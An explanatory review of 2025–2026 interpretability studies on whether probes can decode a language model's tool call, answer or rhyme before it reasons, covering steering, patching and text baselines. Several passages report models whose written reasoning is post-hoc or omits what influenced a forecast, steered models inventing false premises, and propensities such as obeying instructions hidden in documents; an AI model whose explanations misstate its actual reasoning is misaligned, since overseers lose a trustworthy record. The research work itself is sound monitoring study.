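In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a "tool vector" for each tool by averaging a model's activations at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests. To predict which tool a new request needed, they found the tool vector closest to the model's activations for that request. To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they subtracted the vector for a from the vector for b and added a scaled copy of the difference to the activations once, just before the model started to write.

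Fifteen tools give 210 possible switches from one tool to another. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of these switches. Without steering, the models named the target at most 1% of the time. Steering with random directions of the same length produced at most three of the 210 switches.

In the last layer, steering may do little more than make the first token of the target's name more likely. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, and last-layer steering never switched a model from one of these to another. But in the middle layers, steering with the tool vectors switched more calls than steering with a direction that only raised the score of the target's name. Wu and colleagues conclude that the tool vectors capture part of the choice before the final layer.

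It is harder to show that a model's choice of tool can be read from its activations than to show that the choice can be changed. A separate program that saw only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as predictions from the model's activations did. To separate the model's choice from the meaning of the request, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes made a model choose a different tool for the same request. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B's last-layer activations matched the tool it chose with the ordering it was given 172 times, and the tool it chose with the other ordering 75 times. The counts were 76 to 76 for Qwen3 4B and 92 to 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only the Gemma result is clear evidence that the activations contain the model's own choice as well as the meaning of the request.

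### Answers before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied answers instead of actions. It used yes-or-no questions and five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which can write a chain of thought but are not reasoning models. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and probes predicted the model's final answer from the activations at that last colon. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models.

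| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does this conclusion fit the premises? | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 |

On the first two tasks, reasoning hardly improved the models' accuracy, and the probes were almost perfect. Cox and his co-authors suggest that the probes did worst on the logic questions because the models work out those answers during the reasoning. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning helped about as much with sports as with logic, yet the sports probes were much better. Also, on the logic questions, Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning (24 percentage points) and had the best probe, while Gemma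 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst.

The team also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with subtly mistaken reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers to the anachronism questions. A model can therefore have an answer ready before it reasons and still give a different one if the written reasoning supports it.

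Steering along the probe's direction also changed answers more often than steering in random directions of the same length. Some of the steered models then invented a premise. For example, one justified its answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. GPT-5-mini judged that 108 of 200 randomly sampled responses contained both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow.

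Cox and colleagues call what they decoded a "pre-committed answer". They suspect that the probes detect a general concept, such as impossibility, that determines the answer to the question being asked, and they doubt that the model has a dedicated signal for "my answer is yes". They also acknowledge that they kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have worked partly by directly changing which words it chose there.

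The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Probes of the model had an AUC above 0.9 only on the anachronism questions, and steering had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that reasoning models settle on most answers during the chain of thought. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, the same model's tool calls were highly predictable before it began to reason, so predictability seems to depend on the type of decision as well as the type of model.

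### Forecasts with the reasoning left out

Researchers can also find out what a model would answer before reasoning by making it answer immediately. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict real events, such as where a court hearing will be held. They started its response with an empty block of reasoning, so it had to give its forecast next.

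The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets that differed from its training data. The model stated almost the same confidence with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. Sarfati and his co-authors conclude that the model has largely fixed its forecast before it begins to reason.

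The answers still differed on at least a third of the questions, but some of these differences may be due to chance. The team asked a smaller version of the model the same questions ten times each, with reasoning. Even at the least random setting, only 66% of its answers matched its most common answer to that question. An immediate answer may therefore agree with a reasoned one about as often as two reasoned answers agree with each other.

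The team's probes predicted whether the smaller model's forecast would turn out to be correct, not what the forecast would be, with an AUC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. The probes could also detect influences that the written reasoning left out. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this clearly changed the probability the model gave for its forecast, but in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues see the activations as a better record of what influenced a forecast than the model's own explanation.

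### A decision that takes shape during the reasoning

Some decisions are hard to predict from a model's internal state before it starts reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B read transcripts of group conversations and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model generated any text, probes predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the transcripts reached 0.631, a difference within the margin of error. After the model had reasoned, the probes reached 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model formed its decision while reasoning, but they caution that the later probes may partly be reading what the model has just written.

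The researchers also trained a version of the model to give its decision without reasoning first. Probes could now predict the decision at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. So training a model to respond differently can change when its decision becomes decodable, even if the task stays the same.

### Predicting a probability

A reasoning model may respond to the same prompt differently each time. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict how likely a behaviour was. They tested four reasoning models on six behaviours, including refusing a request, siding with a user who was in the wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. When they ran each prompt ten times, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced the behaviour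 in some runs but not in others, depending on the model and the behaviour.

To track the probability of a behaviour through a response, the researchers cut the response off after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times from there. The share of completions that contained the behaviour estimates the model's propensity at that point. Small differences in wording could change this propensity a lot. For one request that the model might refuse, it complied 70% of the time after beginning "Okay, so I need to", but only 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to".

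Linear probes then learned to predict these propensities from the activations at the end of each sentence. On new prompts, they were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for free-form responses and by 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions. Some of this error comes from estimating each propensity from only ten completions. If the true probability is 0.5, such an estimate is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to be off by that much. The probes identified the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases.

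A probe trained only on finished answers, where the behaviour had already occurred or not, was much worse at predicting the behaviour from earlier reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent a future behaviour differently from one already in the text. They write that the predictive features capture "the model's intentions".

They also used the probes to control the models' behaviour. At each step, the model writes several candidate sentences, and a program keeps the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter model preferred immediate rewards in 46% of its answers, and this method could lower that to 5% or raise it to 89%. The method does not change the model's activations and works as long as the probe's predictions are accurate, so its success does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

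### The parallel with Haynes's experiments

Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and their colleagues decoded a button press before the volunteer reported having decided on it. The AI studies decode an action or answer before the model has written the reasoning that appears to lead to it. In both fields, some researchers have concluded that the choice comes before the person's awareness of it or the model's explanation of it.

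The AI decoders are far more accurate than those in the scanner studies, partly because researchers can record the whole network without noise. If both outcomes are equally common and the probe's scores for each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%, and an AUC of 0.95 to about 88%. These predictions remove roughly 0.3 and 0.5 bits of uncertainty, at least ten times as much as predictions with the scanner studies' 60% accuracy.

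Researchers can also return a model to an earlier state and continue from there as often as they like, as Kortukov's team did after every sentence. Nobody can return a volunteer to her state seven seconds before she pressed a button. Steering also lets researchers change the early activity, which Haynes's team did not do in its experiments.

But the scores are higher partly because the task is easier. In the scanner, the volunteers faced the same situation on every trial, so whatever predicted left or right had to come from them. In the tool-calling studies, the prompts differ, and some contain a plain request for something a listed tool can do. A closer parallel would be to run a single prompt many times and predict which runs will end in a tool call. No probe of the pre-generation state could do this, because the model computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt.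 The runs diverge only once tokens are sampled at random. Such a probe can therefore at most estimate the probability of a tool call given the prompt, which may be close to 0 or 1 for some requests and near 0.5 for others.

The chain of thought also differs from a volunteer's report of when she decided, because the model writes it before acting, while she gives her report after pressing the button. Her report cannot affect the press, but the model's reasoning may help produce its action, even when a probe can predict that action in advance. Similarly, a teacher may be almost certain what answer a good student will get in a long division problem, but the student still has to do the working to get it.

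## What else could a successful probe be reading?

A second copy of a language model can predict the model's output perfectly. If both copies receive the same prompt and the same random seed, which determines the random draws, and the hardware adds no variation, they will produce the same answers and tool calls. The copy predicts by repeating the computation, which would work equally well for a program that prints random digits. Nobody would say that such a program intends its next digit, so even perfect accuracy is not evidence of an intention. Whether a prediction is such evidence depends on which information the predictor uses. A probe is much simpler than a copy of the model, so it must rely on some particular pattern in the activations, and that pattern may have little to do with a decision.

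### What the prompt leaves open

A probe can read at most a propensity from the pre-generation state, because the random draws come later. Suppose a model calls a tool in 70% of its runs on a certain prompt. The most accurate yes-or-no probe of this state would always predict a call, and it would be wrong in 30% of the runs. Its AUC within that prompt would be exactly 0.5, because every run gets the same score.

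If p is the propensity for a prompt, the highest possible expected accuracy on that prompt is the larger of p and 1 − p. In a test set where half the prompts have a propensity of 0.98 and half have 0.6, the expected accuracy of any probe of the pre-generation state is at most 79%. A probe that scores 95% must therefore have been tested mostly on prompts with propensities near 0 or 1. Such a probe has learned which prompts usually lead to the action, but it cannot have detected which of several possible outcomes will occur in a particular run.

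A score pooled over many prompts hides this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs could assign each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and gets one wrong. Its AUC is therefore 0.90 over both tasks together, but 0.5 within either task.

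If the model always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines the outcome, but a probe may still be unable to read it. The question "What is the 5,000th prime number?" determines its answer, yet hardly anyone could give it without working it out. Similarly, a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens to reach an outcome that the prompt had already determined.

### Features of the prompt

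Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 500 of which come with a suitable tool. It calls a tool in 475 of those cases (95%) and in 15 of the others (3%). A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is present would predict a call in the 500 cases that have one. It would be right about the 475 calls made with a suitable tool and the 485 requests with neither a suitable tool nor a call, for an accuracy of 96% and an AUC of 0.96. The 40 errors are all cases in which the model did something unusual, and those are the ones a developer would most like to predict. The probes in *Therefore I am. I Think* had AUCs in this range, so a feature this simple could account for much of their success.

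The standard control is a classifier given only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one that represents each prompt by how often each word in the vocabulary occurs, with more weight for words that few prompts contain. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each word, just as a probe learns a weight for each activation. The study also tried word pairs, short sequences of letters and prompt length as inputs, and compared its probes with the best text classifier. In the button-press studies, a decoder given only the previous press served the same purpose.

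In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B decided whether to join a group conversation. Probes did not clearly beat such a baseline (AUC 0.631) before the reasoning began, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through it, when their AUCs were 0.64 to 0.68. At the very end, the AUC jumped to 0.976. The decision therefore became readable late, but four measured positions and 196 examples are too few to show exactly when.

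Mendi and Bent obtained the low early scores only after removing a shortcut from the data. The examples where the assistant should speak came from specially constructed scenarios, while many of those where it should stay silent came from ordinary background conversation. A probe could score well by telling these two sources apart, so the researchers compared examples within the same type of scenario. They also trained probes to identify what the conversation was missing, such as a correction or a definition. Before the reasoning began, these probes were right about 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, their accuracy had fallen to about 34%. So the model's activations first carried information about the situation and only later about the decision. When the conversations were complete rather than shortened,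 however, the early activations did predict the decision modestly better than the text did.

Word counts miss much of what a text means, so they can be too weak a baseline. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used a separate model to convert the text into a numerical summary of its meaning. They had four language models write 500 stories each, using the instruction "Write a long story". Another model then marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes predicted the labels of later events from the activations at the end of an earlier one. They did better than predictions based only on how common each label was for at least four events ahead, but the probes outperformed both of the main text baselines only for the next event.

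Even when a probe outperforms its baseline, the information may still be in the text. The text so far determines the activations, so a capable enough system given only the text, such as a copy of the model, could predict anything a probe can. Jung and his co-authors accept this limit on their result, which shows at most that the information is easier to extract from the activations than from the text summaries they tried.

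Whether probes appear to have an advantage can also depend on the method they are compared with. In one set of tests in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by almost 0.4 in AUC. They differed from the best of several dedicated safety classifiers by less than 0.02, and were slightly worse than it at predicting the model's behaviour.

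Li and his colleagues also distinguish recognising a harmful request from predicting an unsafe response, which people often confuse. In their example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic description of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests gave this case a score of 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses gave it 0.069. Both were right, but a developer who used the harmful-request probe to predict the model's response would have expected an unsafe one.

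To check that the second probe was not just recognising harmful requests, the researchers tested it on harmful requests alone. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.983 on all requests. Harmfulness in general therefore can't explain its success, though finer differences between the requests, such as topic or wording, still could. The AUCs on all requests were lower for three other models, from 0.889 to 0.938. In the tool example, the same check would use only the 500 requests that came with a suitable tool.

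Probes seem to add more when predicting what a model will do than when predicting whether its answer will be right. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about 3 percentage points over the best text baseline. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make up an answer by 7.4 points over word counts. For questions about events after the model's training data ended, the gain was 9.6 points. This makes sense because the model produces the refusal, while whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model.

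### The word about to be written

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that word. If the model is weighing several possible answers, a probe may therefore detect the answer the model is about to mention rather than the one it will finally choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two sets of probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

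Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial reasoning problems with several candidate answers. The candidates all play the same role, so no surface feature identifies the right one. The researchers had the models write out their reasoning, then an answer. They kept only the runs that ended in the right answer and recorded the activations at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. In the main analysis, the model had not yet mentioned the right candidate at that point.

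From these activations, the probes predicted the next candidate with 96.6% accuracy and the final answer with only 22.1%. The chance levels differ slightly because the next candidate was always wrong, so a probe could predict it more accurately just by learning to exclude the right answer.

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
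| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The last row comes from a public set of logic puzzles. Too few suitable cases came before the model named the answer, so the row also includes some positions from after that point.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Probe accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Anyone who tested a probe only one token before the answer would have concluded that it could read the model's decision.

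Han and his co-authors checked whether their probes were bad at detecting final answers. They added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probes. With the signal at full strength, accuracy rose to 97.5%. At a tenth of that strength it was 31.7%, and at a thirtieth it was 24.9%, still above the 22.1% without any added signal. If the model carried the final answer in the same form as the artificial signal, it must have done so very faintly, but it could have carried the answer in another form.

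The same paper includes a counterexample. Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test, and the researchers used a different type of probe, which could draw on all the preceding activations. They tested it at every point in the reasoning where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. The baseline in each case was always guessing the most common letter. Across 467 questions, the probes beat it by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by only 23 for the next option.

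Several checks suggest the probe was reading something about the model's own answer. It already beat the baseline by 40 points before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. Repeating the last option mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

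The model, task, positions and probe all changed between these experiments, so nobody can tell which change reversed the result. The researchers tried to separate the effects by testing two models on each of two tasks, but some of the probes did not train properly. The counterexample shows that a probe can read a model's eventual answer long before the model writes it, but the answer may not have been settled by then, since a strong leaning would also be readable. A researcher who wants to claim that a probe reads more than the next word should train a second probe to predict the next word from the same positions.

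### Preparing for later words, or just useful for them

A probe can predict later words from activations that the model computed only to choose the next one. In a recipe, for example, activations that represent cooking help the model predict the next word, and they are also evidence that "onion" will appear twenty words later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this explanation "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something it does not need yet because it will be useful later.

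Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. At each position, the model's computation affects the prediction of the next token, and later positions can also draw on the results. If ℓᵢ is the error in the prediction at position i, training adjusts the computation at that position to reduce

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

The later terms reward preparation. Wu and his co-authors devised "myopic" training, which keeps only ℓᵢ. A myopic model can still use whatever earlier positions happen to compute, but training never rewards those positions for being useful later. The difference in performance between normal and myopic models therefore measures how much preparation helps.

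They first built a task in which preparation should help a lot. The model received a series of random numbers. Usually it only had to repeat the current number, x, but at random moments it had to add up the values of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it is better to calculate each one as its number arrives. The normal model did this, and probes could read the sine from its activations before it was needed. When one position in ten required the sum, the normal model's error was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

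With ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The difference of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A version that could not use any earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model still benefited greatly from what earlier positions had computed. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models. Preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters.

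Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out a third possibility in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns a computation that is useful at some positions, it may also perform it at others. They also trained very small models on children's stories and found a much larger gap between normal and myopic training than Wu's team had, with errors of 2.53 and 3.29 respectively. Probes for grammatical features worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so preparation seems to matter for more complex properties of the story.

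But preparation did not explain why probes could predict later words in Gemma 2 2B. Rofin and colleagues measured whether removing a feature mostly changed the model's prediction of the next token or its predictions of later ones. They then trained a linear probe to predict tokens a few positions ahead. The features the probe relied on most tended to be those that affected the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the idea that features used to predict the next token also happen to carry information about later ones. The result covers a small model and words at most about five tokens ahead, so larger models might still prepare for a distant answer or action.

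How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes on ordinary text became less accurate with each additional token ahead. At eight tokens, their accuracy overlapped with that of predictions based only on word frequency, at every layer of all three models. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed activations into a small set of codes instead of using probes, then measured how much the codes for the text so far had in common with those for the text to come. The activations kept information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but the information was mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered.

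### Difficulty and uncertainty

An agent might do short multiplications itself and use a calculator for long ones. A probe that detects only how hard a problem is would then predict many of its tool calls. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes of a model's activations before it began generating predicted how hard people find a problem, with scores between 0.83 and 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64), and these scores fell as the reasoning model GPT-OSS was set to reason for longer. The activations before reasoning seem to carry less information about the outcome when more of the work is still to come.

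Esfandyaridoulabi's team measured how much task difficulty could contribute to predictions that an agent will fail. In their collections of repeated runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUC were between runs by different agents or on different tasks. A predictor using only task difficulty reached an AUC of up to 0.945. When the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same agent on the same task, early monitors, including activation probes, typically had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents.

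A monitor only needs to know how difficult tasks are to decide which should get more computing time, but to decide whether to stop a run, it has to distinguish that run from others on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only when the AUC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. Comparing runs on the same prompt would also work for tool calls, using prompts that only sometimes lead to a call and activations from after the first random draw.

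A probe could also predict some actions by reading only the model's uncertainty, because a model that gives similar probabilities to several next tokens may be more likely to hesitate or ask for help. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) included a control for this in *Confidence Without Cause*, a study that added irrelevant details to physics problems, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Changing the floor area from 10 to 80 square metres reduced Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the correct answer by a factor of 2.8.

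Their probe predicted which problems would show a large effect of this kind with an AUC of 0.760, clearly better than the 0.651 reached by a classifier based on the words of the problem. But a classifier that used only how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens reached 0.727, which was not significantly different from the probe. The probe's AUC was still 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its signal that a probe for correctness could explain, so it was not simply detecting problems that the model would get wrong.

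### Flexible probes, many layers and few examples

A probe is trained on examples, so a flexible one can learn much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. The activations cannot encode these labels, so a probe has to memorise which label each word has. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 93% on the control task, most of its success may be due to its flexibility. If it scores 60% on the control task, the activations probably contribute much more.

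Han's team tried increasingly flexible probes on activations from before the model began reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million adjustable numbers. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96%, but on new examples it stayed between 16% and 19%, around the chance level of 18%, because the larger probes had only memorised their training examples.

Testing on new examples does not help if the researcher also uses them to choose the best layer. Suppose a probe has no information and is tested on 100 balanced cases. Its accuracy will be 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If there are 32 layers and their errors are independent, the best layer will score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but many studies also search over positions, which increases it. Mendi and Bent avoided the problem by choosing the layer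 within the training data and using the test examples only once.

Small samples also make a probe's score unstable. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained a difficulty probe repeatedly on random sets of 125 problems. The average AUC was 0.815, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so two probes trained the same way could easily differ by 0.1. Mishra's team tested its probe on 15 new groups of problems and got an AUC of 0.820, higher than in the original data. But the AUC was below 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so part of the high score came from telling the types apart.

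The training and test data can also be too similar. In the older recordings that Li's team examined, the same requests appeared in both sets, and the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the correct labels. The team removed both problems before measuring the AUC of 0.983, keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the train-test split.

### When a probe fails

Information can be present even when a probe performs at chance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests only whether a linear rule can extract the information. In one study it describes, a more flexible probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than linear probes did.

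Other ways of reading activations can miss information that a linear probe finds easily. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined models with a hidden concept. One common method applies the model's own final step to the activations to see which words they make most likely. In some conditions, this method did not rank the hidden word highly, although linear probes identified the concept almost perfectly.

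A probe may also fail because its training went wrong. When Han's team tried its second type of probe on the DecisionDepth problems, most of the probes for Qwen3.5-4B's next candidate did not improve during training. Yet the team had predicted the same model's next candidate with 96.6% accuracy on problems of this kind using the simpler probe, although with the model's thinking mode switched off. If the team had tried only the second type, it might have concluded that the activations contained no information about the next candidate.

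Adding an artificial signal to the activations can help show why a probe fails. On general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues tried to predict the model's answer from one layer of the pre-generation state, but accuracy was only 26.6%, against 25% for chance. When they added a signal for the answer, the same probe found it every time at full strength and 88% of the time at a tenth of that strength. The probe was therefore working, and the original activations did not contain a signal of that form and strength. They might still have contained the answer in a form that nobody had tested.

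## Does the model use the information that the probe finds?

A language model's activations can predict a later word without playing much part in choosing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found an example of this in short stories. They gave several models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe to predict, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, which of the four most common animals the model would mention. In Llama-3 8B, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

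The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had already chosen its animal by that token, the other prompt's animal should have appeared in the story. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested this way, and usually the animal did not change. The models still had access to the first sentence of the original story, and they may have picked an animal to fit it only when they had to name one.

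### Patching, steering and ablation

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can patch, steer or ablate the activations that carry it and see whether the model behaves differently. A rhyming couplet is a convenient test for all three methods. Suppose the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the model usually ends the second line with "night". A probe can predict this rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.

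In patching, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt in which the first line ends with "fear" instead of "fright", and saves the activations at the line break. She then runs the original prompt, replaces the activations at the line break with the saved ones, and lets the model write the second line. If that line rhymes with "fear", changing these activations is enough to change the rhyme. If it still rhymes with "fright", the model may be getting the rhyme from somewhere else, such as the word "fright" itself, which is still in the prompt and which the model still has access to.

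Steering, the method that reversed some models' decisions to call a tool, adds a direction to the activations. In the rhyming case, the direction could be the average difference between the activations at the line break after first lines that rhyme with "fear" and after first lines that rhyme with "fright". The experimenter can add any multiple of this direction, so steering may push the activations well outside their normal range. If the rhyme changes, that shows that moving the activations in this direction can influence it.

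Ablation takes something away. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the experimenter can remove the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

If a researcher removes the information that the probe finds, and the model stops rhyming but still writes sensible lines, it was probably relying on that information. If it keeps rhyming, either it did not use the information or it had another copy.

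Many studies intervene on "features" instead. To find them, researchers train a separate network to break the activations into thousands of parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers can then switch a feature off or turn it up.

### A rabbit at the line break

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes couplets. The model might choose a rhyming word before it starts the second line and write towards it, or it might write word by word and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

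Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the last word, as we would expect if the model had been writing towards "rabbit".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes two further tests by Lindsey's team. In one, they suppressed both rhyme words and injected a feature for "green" at one position after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In the other, they injected a planned word into a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the lines ended with that word.

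Lindsey and his colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They could not tell whether their method had missed features in the rest or the model does not always plan. Anthropic has not released the model or the network used to find the features, so nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the whole experiment.

### Readable but unused

*Where's the Plan?* looked for the same thing in the openly available model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Its probes predicted the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model of each family, probes worked clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3 this gap grew steadily with size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

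The study then patched the line break, using five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best single layer made the second line rhyme with the other prompt's first line in 63% of samples. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. In all the other models, patching the line break had almost no effect. The table gives the share of second lines that followed the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at once.

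| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The high numbers for the last word mainly measure how often each model produces a rhyme, and are not evidence of planning. The prompts in a pair differ only in that word, so patching every layer there has nearly the same effect as changing the word in the prompt.

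A probe can read the rhyme at the line break even in models that do not use it there, possibly because a model gathers information from earlier tokens at every position. If the model draws heavily on the preceding word at the line break, its activations there will contain information about that word's sound, whether or not any later step uses it. When these models reach the end of the second line, they can get the sound directly from the first line.

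In Gemma-3-27B, the source of the rhyme seems to shift from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word works in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. The researchers traced this shift to five attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position to another. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes, while doing the same with random sets of heads redirected none.

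Still, this shows only that the line break carries information about the rhyme that the model uses at the end of the second line. That information might be no more specific than "rhymes with fright", copied from the previous word. The study did not test whether the model fitted the words in between to the ending, as Claude seemed to do with "powerful habit".

### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

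Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two requirements for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

They tested both requirements in five Qwen-3 models, using couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the line's ending sound and boosted those for a different sound. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. By their definition, that counts as forward planning.

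To test for backward planning, they took second lines that the models had written with and without steering and removed the last word of each. Then they steered the models towards the new rhyme and had them complete both kinds of line. If the lines written under steering had been leading up to the new rhyme, the models should have completed those lines with it more often. The models succeeded about equally often with both, though the larger ones tended to do slightly better with the lines written under steering.

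When the researchers traced how the larger models produced their rhymes, they found little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the models to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the difference between the average activations for two rhymes. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma3 27B agrees with the patching results for that model.

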